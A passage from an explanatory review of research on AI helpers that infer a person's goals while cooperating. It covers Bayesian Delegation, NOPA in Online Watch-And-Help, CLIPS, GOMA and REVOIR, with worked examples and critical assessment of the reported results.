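| Greedy | 71.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Bayesian Delegation makes three of its four partners much faster than they are with their own type, but so does almost any agent that can plan for shared sub-tasks. A greedy agent saves about 12 steps when paired with Bayesian Delegation and about 10 when paired with an agent that has uniform priors. Two agents with uniform priors need about 50 steps, and replacing one of them with an agent that has a sensible prior brings the total below 39. One agent with a sensible prior seems to be enough for the team to work quickly, provided that the other watches what it does.

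Averaged over all partners of other types, Bayesian Delegation takes 48.25 steps, uniform priors 48.84 and fixed beliefs 50.00, with standard errors near 0.75. The lead over uniform priors is 0.6 steps, less than one standard error. Each average leaves out the agent's own type, so the averages cover slightly different partners, but the gap is similar for the three partners that both agents worked with. With those partners, Bayesian Delegation averages 52.1 steps and uniform priors 52.9. Wang and colleagues call their algorithm the best ad hoc collaborator of the five. It has the lowest average, but the evidence that it beats uniform priors is weak. There is much stronger evidence that it beats divide and conquer and Greedy, which it leads by about 14 steps.

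The partners are also less strange than "ad hoc" might suggest, because all five types use the same list of sub-tasks and the same planner, and each differs from Bayesian Delegation in only a few respects. A person might divide the work in a way that isn't on the list, for example by staying at the knife and expecting others to bring them everything. They might also stop to clear a counter, which completes no sub-task, so the algorithm could only model it as a poor attempt at one.

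### Later work with the algorithm

The people in Wang and colleagues' experiment only watched. There seems to be no published study in which people play in these kitchens alongside Bayesian Delegation, or in which another agent trains with it as a partner.

Speed is one likely reason. *Resonating Minds* (2021), a paper on a faster cooking agent, reran Wang and colleagues' code on all nine tasks and got an average of 36.5 steps, close to the original 35.3, which independently supports the main result. But each agent took about 28 seconds to choose a move, and an average episode lasted more than 35 minutes. A person would make several moves in those 28 seconds, so the agent's plan would be for a kitchen that had already changed.

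The team then limited planning to at most two simulated runs of ten steps each. A time step for both agents took 1.3 seconds instead of 56, but the average rose to 51 steps. With a single run of one step, a time step took 0.27 seconds, and the cooks finished 53 per cent of the tasks, compared with 92 per cent with full planning. Poor planning hurts Bayesian Delegation in several ways because the cost estimates are also used to compute the prior and the likelihoods.

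Their own agent needs about 0.01 seconds per decision. It predicts the one action it would take in its partner's position, rather than calculating a value for every possible move, and gives a guess about the partner more weight if the partner takes that action. With the best settings for each task, it finished 89 per cent of the tasks in an average of 61 steps. That success rate is somewhat inflated, since the team chose those settings after trying every combination on the same tasks. Even so, the agent did better than the slower Bayesian Delegation at making a mixed salad in Open-Divider and Partial-Divider.

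*Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) extends the algorithm more directly. In its version of the kitchen, new orders arrive while the agents are cooking, and in some tests each agent sees only its own half of the room and the counter between them. The agent then has to rely on indirect evidence. For example, if a chopped tomato appears on the shared counter, there must be a knife on the other side, and if a plate disappears, the partner must have taken it.

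The agents can also send messages, and do so when they are unsure about the allocation. Groholski and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely, and set the threshold for sending a message at 70 per cent of the maximum. In the invented example with the tomato and the lettuce, the entropy is 99 per cent of the maximum before anyone moves, 80 per cent after one pair of moves and 54 per cent after two. An agent following this rule would send a message at the start and after the first pair of moves, but not after the second.

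The listener treats a message as more evidence. A language model estimates how likely the speaker would be to use those words under each allocation, and the listener multiplies this likelihood by those of the moves when it updates its beliefs. If a cook announces that it is chopping the tomato, its partner raises the probability of the matching allocations, but can lower it again if the cook then walks towards the lettuce.

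When the agents could see everything, messages made little difference, and the agents that used them performed about as well as an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation. When half the room was hidden, agents with messages were 18 steps faster on average than the same agents without them. Groholski and colleagues report an average speedup of 0.585, measured here against the silent agents rather than one agent working alone. The benefit generally grew with the number of orders. They ran each condition only six times, both cooks were programs, and messages always arrived and carried no penalty.

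*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) also tracks a partner's role but uses a language model to plan. Two agents make burritos in a kitchen where fires can break out. A Bayesian filter estimates which of six roles the teammate has taken on, such as preparing the rice, assembling or serving. The language model receives a summary of these estimates, along with an instruction to avoid duplicating work, and chooses the next action. The filter resembles Bayesian Delegation but tracks only the teammate's role rather than inferring an allocation for the whole team.

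Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) compare their robot cook with an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. The robot takes turns with a person and must infer which of 30 dishes the person is making. In the simulations, a program plays the person by following a valid sequence of steps for the chosen dish. Many of the dishes start in similar ways. Stew and salad, for example, both call for onion, tomato and salt. An action that is equally likely under several recipes does not help the robot tell them apart, and Ghose and colleagues argue that Bayesian Delegation therefore stays uncertain for too long.

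Their robot tries to make the person's goal clear sooner. If the person seems to be making either oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for both. This leaves the person to choose between the salt and the sugar, which reveals the dish. Ghose and colleagues report that their method identifies the goal earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they tested. The task is hard for Bayesian Delegation, though. With one action per turn, the cooks can't collide or share a sub-task, so the joint planning that helped it succeed in Full-Divider is no use here. The robot also has to infer the recipe, which Wang and colleagues' cooks all know from the start.

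## Planning help while the goal is uncertain

Ghose and colleagues' robot cook has to infer the recipe during cooking. Similarly, Online Watch-And-Help, which Puig and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires a household helper to infer a simulated human's goal while she works. The helper has no recording to study and starts when she does, in the same apartment. If it waits until it is sure of her goal, she may already have finished, but if it acts on a bad guess, it may get in her way or undo something she has done.

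The helper can see the whole apartment and every action the simulated human takes, so it only has to infer her goal. She can see everything too, so when she walks to a cupboard, the helper can assume she knows what is in it. Puig and colleagues leave partial visibility to future work.

### Five chores and 661 goals

The goals come from five types of task. Nobody tells the helper about the types, which exist to make the goals resemble ordinary chores.

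| Task | What the goal requires | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | One to three each of plates, forks and one kind of glass, on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven items, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | Three to seven items, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
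| Prepare a meal | One to three each of salmon, apples and either cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

Table setting has 12 goals because there are three possible numbers of place settings, two kinds of glass and two tables. The dishwasher has 315 because a goal can include any mix of four kinds of item. There are 20 ways to choose three items, 35 ways to choose four, and so on up to 120 ways to choose seven. Dishwasher and fridge goals together make up 95 per cent of all goals.

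The helper has to infer different things in different chores. When someone puts an apple in the fridge, the helper learns the location but still doesn't know how many more items she wants, which could be anywhere from two to six. If she takes two forks out of a drawer, the helper can infer a good deal about the plates but nothing about which table she will use.

Puig and colleagues generated a large training set of 6,000 episodes and a small one of 300 by running the simulated human alone in five apartments. They tested helpers on 100 episodes in two other apartments and averaged the results over three runs.

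### How the helper guesses

In NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance), the helper keeps a set of particles, each containing a guessed goal and a prediction of what the simulated human will do next if that is her goal. At every step, the helper updates the particles, picks a useful sub-goal and takes one action towards it.

The helper guesses the goal using a neural network called the goal proposal network. The network uses changes since the start in the number of objects in each place in the apartment, such as one more fork on the kitchen table. The helper draws 20 goals from the network's output, and some of them may be identical.

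The network uses the first state and the current one but ignores everything that happened in between. Puig and colleagues designed it this way because it learns from episodes in which the simulated human works alone. A helper changes the order in which objects are moved, so a network that had learned to rely on that order might make worse predictions. The drawback is that until somebody moves something, the network can do little more than propose goals that were common in training.

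Inverse planning then narrows down the guesses. For each of the 20 goals, the helper runs the simulated human's planner to predict her next 15 steps. When she acts, the helper discards every goal whose predicted plan doesn't contain that action. In the published algorithm, the action can come anywhere in the plan, so the helper keeps a goal whose plan is to fetch a plate and then a fork, even if she fetches the fork first. When no goals are left or the 15 steps are up, the helper draws 20 new goals from the network and plans again.

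The surviving particles serve as the posterior. If 18 of 20 include a plate on the kitchen table, the helper treats that condition as 90 per cent likely.

NOPA makes 20 short plans and then looks actions up in them for up to 15 steps, which takes much less computation than planning for all 661 goals at every step. Puig and colleagues point out that earlier inverse-planning methods relied on hand-designed shortcuts to save time.

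In one test episode, the simulated human had to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2, she walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped its guesses involving apples and salmon, which were nearby but not in the dishwasher, but it didn't act yet. At step 8, she picked up a fork, which made a table setting for at least one person very likely. At step 9, the helper set off to fetch a plate, although it didn't yet know which table she wanted. She turned towards the kitchen table at step 10, which settled the location, but the helper needed to see several more actions to narrow its guesses to three place settings.

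### When someone does something unexpected

NOPA's all-or-nothing test matters most when the person does something that has nothing to do with the task.

Suppose 12 of the helper's 20 particles represent setting the table, seven represent loading the dishwasher and one represents getting snacks. The person is setting the table, but she first goes to a cabinet in the living room to put her phone down. The remote control is in that cabinet, so only the snack particle's plan includes the trip. The helper discards the other 19 particles and becomes certain that she wants snacks.

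An observer using the soft-max would start from the same probabilities, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the trip has a likelihood of 0.88 under the snack goal and 0.12 under the other two, the posterior for snacks rises only to 0.28, and setting the table remains the most probable goal at 0.46.

The helper's mistake doesn't last long, though. When the person returns to the kitchen and takes a fork, the snack particle fails as well, and the helper draws 20 new goals. This quick forgetting is useful when somebody changes her mind, because a NOPA helper can abandon a goal after a single action. In the earlier plate example, with β = 1 and one fixed goal, an observer who had seen ten steps towards the table would need to see ten towards the dishwasher to get back to even odds.

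Forgetting also discards evidence. If the person opens a cupboard full of wine glasses and takes none, she probably doesn't need wine glasses. The plans may reflect this until the next redraw, but then the evidence is lost, because no object has moved and the network uses only the first and current states.

Unusual habits are harder for the helper to handle than a single detour. Someone who likes to line everything up on the counter before laying the table will keep contradicting the planner's predictions, even when the helper has guessed her goal correctly. The helper then has to draw new guesses from the network at almost every step, and its inference is hardly better than the network's unfiltered ones.

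*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring the goals of people who make mistakes. It models a person as someone who plans a little, acts and then plans again, so a bad move can result from a search that stopped too early. The method can infer a goal even from actions that lead to failure, which is often when a person most needs help. NOPA's predictions also allow for limited search, but not for a step outside the predicted plan.

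### What a piece of help is worth

Once it has its particles, the helper has to decide what to do, if anything. It doesn't commit to the most probable goal and plan for that. It considers individual conditions, such as a plate being on the kitchen table or the person holding a plate, and gives each one a value:

value = p × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − 5 × (added changes)

Here p is the share of particles in which the condition appears, either in the predicted plan or in the goal. L_M is the number of steps the person would take to bring it about, and L_H is the number the helper would take. The last term measures how much further the apartment would be from its original state. Puig and colleagues set the weights at 1 for the time saved, 1 for the helper's effort and 5 for this disturbance.

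Suppose the person would take 100 steps to get a plate onto the table and the helper would take 20, with one added change. If the probability that she needs the plate there is 0.9, the value of helping is 0.9 × 80 − 20 − 5, or 47. If the probability is 0.2, the value is 0.2 × 80 − 20 − 5, or −9. Helping breaks even at a probability of about 0.31.

If the same numbers applied to the chips, the lone snack particle would give a value of 55, and the helper would make the detour to the living room to fetch them. With the soft-max's probability of 0.28, the value would be about −3.

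The helper can wait without a separate rule for waiting. Its list of candidate conditions includes everything that was true at the start of the episode, and most of those conditions still hold. If a book started on the desk and is still there, having it on the desk takes no steps and changes nothing, so that condition has a value of zero. When every other option has a negative value, the helper chooses a condition like this one, and the plan for achieving it is empty. The helper can therefore stand still for the first eight steps of an episode, then move as soon as one piece of help is likely enough to be needed.

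**Handing over** happens when the helper is surer of the object than of where it should go. Suppose the helper has already picked up a plate. Eighteen of its 20 particles include a plate, nine for the kitchen table and nine for the coffee table. The person would need at least 12 steps to get a plate in her hand, and the helper could give her one in three. She holds a plate in all 18 plans, so the value of the handover is 0.9 × 9 − 3, or 5.1. The handover adds no change because the plate has already left its cupboard. Putting the plate on the kitchen table would take the helper seven steps and the person at least 15, but only nine particles include that condition, so its value is 0.45 × 8 − 7, or −3.4. The helper therefore hands her the plate.

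A handover can also be the quicker option when the goal is clear. In one published example, the simulated human was standing next to the fridge, and the helper gave her an apple to put inside instead of putting it there itself.

The disturbance term leads the helper to put objects back. If the helper is holding a fork that nobody needs, returning it saves the person no time, but it reverses one change, which earns 5. If the drawer is three steps away, the value is 5 − 3 = 2, so the helper puts the fork back. If the drawer is eight steps away, the value is 5 − 8 = −3, so the helper does better to stay where it is and keep the fork.

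L_H appears twice in the formula, once as time that reduces the saving and once as effort. So even when the helper is certain that a condition is needed, it acts only if it can do the job in less than half the time the person would take. This keeps it from rushing to do things she is about to do anyway.

The helper predicts only 15 steps ahead when it estimates L_M, the number of steps the person would need to meet a condition. If a condition appears in a guessed goal but in none of the predicted plans, the helper assumes that the person would need 100 steps. If even one plan meets the condition, the estimate is at most 15. The helper therefore strongly prefers the parts of the job that the person won't get to soon, which is a reasonable way to divide the work without any agreement between them.

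But the break can also stop the helper from handing over the plate. Suppose both tables in the plate example are slightly further from the person, so that none of the plans gets a plate onto either one within 15 steps. The value of putting the plate on the kitchen table jumps from −3.4 to about 35, and the helper will now put the plate on a table even if it considers that table less than 50 per cent likely to be right. The formula doesn't count the time the person would spend moving a misplaced plate. Puig and colleagues intend the helper to hand over objects when it is unsure of the location, but with these settings, whether it does so also depends on how far ahead it plans.

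### How well it works

An oracle, a helper that knows the true goal from the start, reaches a speedup of 1.29. At that speedup, a task that takes the simulated human 100 steps alone takes the two of them about 44. Halving the time would be a speedup of 1. One possible reason the oracle does better than that is that it starts closer to some of the objects. The speedup is also an average of ratios, so a few episodes with very large savings can raise it.

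Puig and colleagues use the oracle as an upper bound, although it isn't a strict one. It plans with the simulated human's hierarchical planner rather than NOPA's value formula, so a helper that knew the true goal and used that formula might do better.

Among the helpers that aren't given the goal, NOPA has the highest speedup. The others differ from it in both the goals they consider and how they choose actions.

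| Helper | Goals it considers | How it chooses its help |
|---|---|---|
| NOPA | 20 from the network, filtered by inverse planning | Value formula |
| Most probable goal | The network's top guess at each step | Plans for that goal |
| Most common action | Same as NOPA | Plans for every guess and takes the most frequent first action |
| Empowerment | 20 random goals at each step | Picks the condition most common in the predicted plans |
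| Random goal | One, drawn at the start | Plans for that goal |

The most informative comparison is with the helper that takes the most common first action, because that helper uses NOPA's inference without the value formula. NOPA does better, so the formula must contribute something beyond good inference. NOPA also beats the helper that follows the most probable goal, which was the best method in the original challenge. But those two differ in both inference and planning, so that result alone can't show which part is responsible.

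Empowerment is the idea that a helper can be useful without knowing the goal, by doing things that would help with many goals. Earlier researchers had some success with it in other settings, but its speedup here is low. Puig and colleagues conclude that a household helper needs to infer the goal as it goes along. The mix of possible goals may partly explain the low speedup. If the random draws treat all 661 goals alike, about 19 in 20 will be for the dishwasher or the fridge, whatever the person is doing.

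The researchers also removed parts of NOPA one at a time:

- **Without the network**, the helper draws its goals at random and then filters them as usual. Its inference is much worse. If all goals are equally likely, 20 draws have only a 3 per cent chance of including the exact goal, and inverse planning can't recover a goal that nobody has proposed.
- **Without inverse planning**, the speedup drops significantly. The network eventually works out the goal from the objects that have moved, but by then the helper has missed much of its chance to help. The full method becomes fairly accurate a good deal earlier.
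- **Without putting things back**, the speedup is only marginally lower, but the helper causes 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the apartment. Speedup barely registers this kind of mess, though a person living there might care about it more than about a few saved steps.

Puig and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of guessed conditions that are correct with the share of true conditions that the helper guessed. Suppose the goal is three place settings and the helper guesses one. Its guess is correct but covers only a third of what the person needs, so the F1 score is 0.5 if each item counts separately. The helper can still start fetching a plate, so a middling score early in the task can be good enough to act on. NOPA has the best scores early in the tasks, when much of the work remains.

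NOPA's lead over the helper that follows the most probable goal is larger when the network learns from 300 episodes instead of 6,000. The smaller training set includes fewer than half of the 661 goals, so the network's top guess is less reliable. This affects NOPA less because it has 20 guesses and a way to filter them, while the other helper has only one guess. Puig and colleagues describe NOPA as very sample-efficient on this basis, but they tried the small training set with only these two methods. The description also applies only to what the network has to learn, since NOPA gets its knowledge of how the simulated human behaves from her planner, which requires no training data.

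### A helper with its partner's planner

The helper uses the same planner as the simulated human, so when it guesses the goal correctly, its prediction can be wrong only because the search involves chance or because something has changed since the helper made the plan.

Small differences in accuracy would compound because a particle has to pass a test after every action. If a particle with the correct goal has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test, it has a 77 per cent chance of surviving five actions. If the planner fits a person's habits less well and the chance of passing each test is 70 per cent, the chance of surviving five actions falls to 17 per cent.

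The shared planner probably affects some results more than others. It generated the network's training episodes, so every helper that uses the network benefits from it indirectly. The ranking of these helpers is therefore more trustworthy than the size of NOPA's lead. The result for the value of inverse planning is the most open to doubt, because removing inverse planning also removes the ability to check guesses against the simulated human's own planner.

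One way to find out would be to give the simulated human a different planner from the one the helper assumes, or to make some of her actions random. Puig and colleagues report no such test, although their small trial with real people gives some reassurance. Puig Fernández's doctoral thesis, *VirtualHome* (2023), which covers both versions of the challenge, presents simulation as a way to develop helpers safely and at scale before they enter real homes. A helper that has its partner's planner skips one of the hardest parts of the move to real homes, which is predicting someone whose way of planning it doesn't know.

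### What has replaced it

NOPA's scores are now mainly of historical interest, because newer helpers use language models to infer goals. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates inverse planning with language models, which generate possible goals and beliefs and estimate how well each one explains the person's actions. The paper includes an experiment with an embodied helper. *MindZero* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its goal-tracking method from *AutoToM*. The method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which normally raises or lowers the weight of each guess as evidence arrives, so a single odd action need not eliminate a guess.

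The more recent *MindZero* replaces NOPA's inference but keeps its helping planner, including the value formula. Its best speedup in Online Watch-And-Help is 19.1 per cent, or 0.19 on the scale used here. The oracle's much higher 1.29 comes from a different test. Zhang and colleagues used 16 test episodes and four of the five task types, leaving out snacks. They didn't run NOPA for comparison, so their results don't show that their helper would beat it on the same episodes.

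## Simulated people who give instructions and answer questions

The helper in Online Watch-And-Help has to infer the goal without talking to the person, but most people who wanted help would ask for it. They would probably keep the request short, such as "Get me the plates", and expect the helper to work out the rest from what they were doing.

Speech also makes the simulated person harder to build. A planner such as Alice produces only actions, so researchers have to get her words from another source.

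### A request as part of a plan

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, present a helper named CLIPS. It assumes that the person chooses a joint plan for both of them, starts on her own part and expects the helper to do the rest. It also assumes that when she speaks, she is communicating part of that plan. With these assumptions, CLIPS doesn't have to reason about what she thinks it believes she wants.

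For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan and estimates how likely the person would be to say what she said if she had that plan in mind. It first runs the plan forward and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, which in the household version means picking things up. It then lists the commands she could form from up to four of those actions. Finally, a language model that has seen 12 examples of commands and matching sentences estimates how likely each command is to come out in her exact words. The language model never has to guess the goal. It only scores a sentence against a plan, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

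P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

In this example with invented numbers, a person walks towards the table and says, "Could you get the plates?" She might be laying the table for dinner, setting out wine and glasses on it, or loading the dishwasher. The three goals start out equally likely.

| Goal | Likelihood of the walk | Likelihood of the words | Posterior, walk only | Posterior, words only | Posterior, both |
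|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Dishwasher | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Her walk fits dinner and wine equally well, and her words fit dinner and the dishwasher equally well, so only dinner fits both. The likelihoods of her words are small because she could have said many other things, but only the ratios between goals matter.

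CLIPS also estimates how reliable the person is, using 33 possible values of the rationality parameter β, from 1/8 to 32. If she wanders, it can lower its estimate of β without ruling out the right goal.

The helper doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. Cooks using Bayesian Delegation do learn from their own actions, which helps them agree on who is doing what. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this can mislead a helper that doesn't know the goal. If the helper has stood still so far and treats its own stillness as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that her goal needs no help.

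### Acting on an uncertain request

CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each goal by its posterior probability. Suppose the helper in the example has found the plates. The middle columns of this table show invented numbers of steps left under each goal, and the last two show the weighted averages.

| Helper's choice | Dinner | Wine | Dishwasher | Expected steps, words only | Expected steps, both |
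|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plates on the table | 10 | 20 | 24 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| Put them in the dishwasher | 24 | 20 | 10 | 17.0 | 22.4 |
| Hand them to her | 13 | 20 | 13 | 13.1 | 13.2 |

A helper that had only heard the request would do best to hand her the plates, while one that had also seen her walk would put them on the table.

The same rule can favour an action that suits several goals over the best action for the most likely goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show this in Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. In one problem, she asks the helper to unlock a red door, but there are two. The first leads to both the blue and the green gem. The second is more efficient if she wants the blue gem, to which CLIPS assigns a higher probability. CLIPS opens the first door. An alternative helper, which samples a goal from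 the posterior and pursues it, opened the other, riskier door 66 per cent of the time. But in the one puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, it confidently took the wrong actions, while the alternative sometimes succeeded by luck.

### How CLIPS did in the household

The simulated person in these tests is a planner that makes prewritten requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based these requests on how people had communicated in exploratory studies. After the request, the planner follows a set plan to the true goal if it can, and otherwise switches to a good joint plan. It also keeps checking the helper's behaviour. If that behaviour becomes ten times more likely under random action than under a joint plan for the planner's goal, the planner gives up on the helper and works alone. Unlike Alice, this simulated person therefore has a model of the helper, but the model only covers whether the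 helper is cooperating, not which goal the helper is pursuing.

The household tests used 25 problems in VirtualHome. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The helper has to infer that she wants three of each. Every problem had between 6 and 12 possible goals, far fewer than in Online Watch-And-Help and few enough for CLIPS to consider them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that considering every goal stops working when there are too many.

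The experiments compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, and with a literal listener, which interprets the words without considering the person's actions or goal. Precision is the share of the helper's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made.

| Helper | Probability of the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
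|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

A score of 0.63 is better than it looks, because some goals remain indistinguishable even after the request.

In this comparison, the helpers stopped updating their beliefs once the person had spoken. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let them keep watching, the precision of the version that used only actions rose to 0.84, and its plans were 3 per cent longer than those of CLIPS in the table. CLIPS became 12 per cent slower on average, mainly because in one problem the helper and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other. In tasks this short, the request seems to help mostly because the helper learns early what it would otherwise learn by watching.

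The results also depend on how well the helper's model of the speaker matches her. For the household problems, the researchers adjusted that model to allow for a person who asks the helper to fetch everything that is left, and they chose the starting assumptions about β to suit the less efficient actions in those problems. The model might fit requests from strangers less well.

The comparison with people used only the gem puzzles. A hundred participants in the United States each saw 15 puzzles, chose the gems the person might want and picked the keys or doors the robot should deal with. The correlation between CLIPS and the average participant was 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The typical participant's correlation with the average was lower, at 0.85 and 0.87, since averaging removes individual quirks. For goals, a version of CLIPS that used only the words reached 0.74 and one that used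 only the actions reached 0.15, so most of the information about the goal in these puzzles came from the request. CLIPS also gave the true goal a higher probability than participants did, 0.74 against 0.67. Nobody collected the same judgements for the household problems, where the ambiguity is more often about the number of items needed, such as forks.

### When a remark is worth making

CLIPS can understand a request but can't reply. The helper in GOMA can do both, and it has more to talk about because neither it nor the simulated human can see the whole apartment. In one example from Ying and colleagues, the two are laying a table for one. The human is looking for a glass, and the helper needs a plate and a fork. Each knows where the other's objects are, but without speech they open one container after another.

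GOMA's helper can tell the human where something is or ask her about it. It keeps a set of guesses about her goal and about what she believes, based on what she has probably seen. For each fact it is confident about, it predicts her plan twice, once with her current beliefs and once as if she had heard the fact. The value of telling her is:

value = KL(her plan after hearing it, her plan before) − C

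KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and C is the penalty for speaking. The helper calculates the value of asking a question the same way, except that it compares its own plans with and without the answer. Silence has a value of zero. At each step, the helper picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the human needs plates and, as far as the helper can tell, is equally likely to try the fridge, the cabinet or the coffee table. If she knew the plates were on the coffee table, she would go straight there, so the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the cost of speaking is 0.3 (an invented figure), the helper tells her where the plates are. If she were already 90 per cent likely to go to the coffee table, the divergence would be about 0.1 and the helper would say nothing. It would also say nothing about the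 salmon in the fridge, because knowing about it wouldn't change her plan.

The divergence measures how much a plan changes, not how many steps the change saves. A remark that redirects her to the next cupboard can therefore have the same value as one that saves her a walk across the apartment. Ying and colleagues use the divergence because a remark's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate directly.

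The simulated human in the household tests is still the Watch-And-Help planner. To ask for help, it picks some of its goal predicates at random, without modeling the helper. A real person might ask for the forks because the helper is standing next to the cutlery drawer, but the simulated human is just as likely to ask for the glasses in front of it.

In the cooking tests, the simulated human uses the planner from Wang and colleagues' kitchens. Both cooks know the recipe, but they work in separate rooms and can't see each other's progress. Hot food cools, so a cook who finishes the burger too early incurs a penalty. The total penalty is the sum of the steps, the messages and the cooling penalty, with each message counting as one step.

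In the kitchen, GOMA had a total cost of 58.1, made up of 46.8 steps, a cooling penalty of 7.9 and about 3.5 messages. Its speedup over one cook working alone was 0.45. The total cost was 65.1 with a helper that never spoke, and higher still, at 72.0, with one that reported every finished sub-goal and regularly asked about the human's progress.

In the household simulations, GOMA reached a speedup of 0.56 over 25 scenarios, more than any other helper. CoELA, a helper built on a language model, sent about three messages per episode, all about its own part of the job. When the human asked it to find a fork, it later reported that it had found one but didn't mention other things she was looking for. Another helper sent about 5.4 messages per episode, mentioning random objects the human didn't know about. It was slightly faster than the silent helper because it occasionally mentioned something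 useful.

This small advantage disappeared with real people. Ying and colleagues recruited 12 participants from three universities, and each did one task alone and one with each of four helpers. After too many irrelevant messages, participants stopped paying attention to the random talker, and it did no better than the silent helper. The simulated human never stops paying attention, so testing with her overstates how useful random messages are.

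GOMA again had the largest speedup, and participants rated it best on all four questions, including whether it understood their goal. CoELA inferred goals by the same method, but participants didn't think it understood theirs. Participants could judge its understanding only from its actions and messages, and its messages were about its own work.

The size of GOMA's lead is uncertain because each helper had only 12 trials. The 60 trials covered 20 scenarios, three trials each, so no scenario tested all five conditions, and some of the differences between helpers may come from the tasks they happened to get.

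### When a question is worth asking

GOMA's helper asks a question when the answer would change its plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, that the answer should improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to suggest what the user might want and to weigh each possibility against the conversation so far. For each possibility, it then simulates the user's answer to a question, updates its beliefs and estimates how well it could do next. The average improvement is the value of the information, which REVOIR compares with the burden of asking, including the user's effort in reading the question and writing a reply.

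In the plates example, suppose the helper can ask, "Table or dishwasher?" Asking takes two steps, and the answer reveals the goal. If the helper has only heard the request, the expected total is 12.2 steps if it asks and 13.1 if it hands over the plates, so it should ask. If it has also seen her walk towards the table, the expected total is 12.3 steps if it asks and 11.8 if it puts the plates on the table without asking, so it should not ask, even though it is still unsure of her goal.

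An agent that asks questions until its uncertainty falls below a threshold can miss this, and it may also ask about things that don't affect the task.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text-based benchmark in which a helper cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. A language model plays the user. Its instructions list the preferences, and it answers questions about them, but it doesn't plan, act or model the helper. Because the user does no physical work, the helper can learn only from what the user says.

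These are the results for users whose preferences the helpers had not seen before:

| Helper | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct, a standard way of prompting a language model to reason and act | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
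| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as the helper that always asks, while asking a tenth as many questions. The helper that knew every preference still failed to satisfy about a third of them, which suggests that much of the remaining failure comes from carrying out the task.

The decision rule explains only part of these results, which come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, versions that used the same rule for asking but treated each guess as a complete set of preferences satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent, no better than ReAct. The penalty for each question was also only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1. Even 22 questions would have brought a penalty of only about 0.01, so REVOIR limited its questions here mainly because it estimated that more answers would add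 little.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in ADAPT it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. A helper in a real kitchen could start on the parts it was sure of and ask about the milk when it got to the fridge.

A helper can sometimes save effort by acting first and letting the user object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user could correct a bad answer. In tests with one small language model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible. Human annotators agreed with 72 of the simulated user's 89 decisions to accept or reject an answer, but they accepted ten of the 18 answers it had rejected. This simulated user is fussier than people are, which could make a helper seem to need more clarification than it does. The annotators didn't check the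 simulated users in the cooking tasks, and no real person used REVOIR live.

### Goals that emerge in conversation

All these methods assume that the person knows what she wants from the start. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Someone planning a cake may begin by asking for ingredients, then decide that it has to serve 12 people and later remember that one of them can't have dairy. The paper's method, GOOD, keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. As the conversation goes on, a language model adds new goals, removes those that no longer fit and compares the rest in pairs. The helper bases its next action on the goals that win most of their comparisons, and it can bring up the doubtful ones in further conversation. Another call to the language model determines whether the helper acts or keeps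 talking, without calculating how useful an answer would be.

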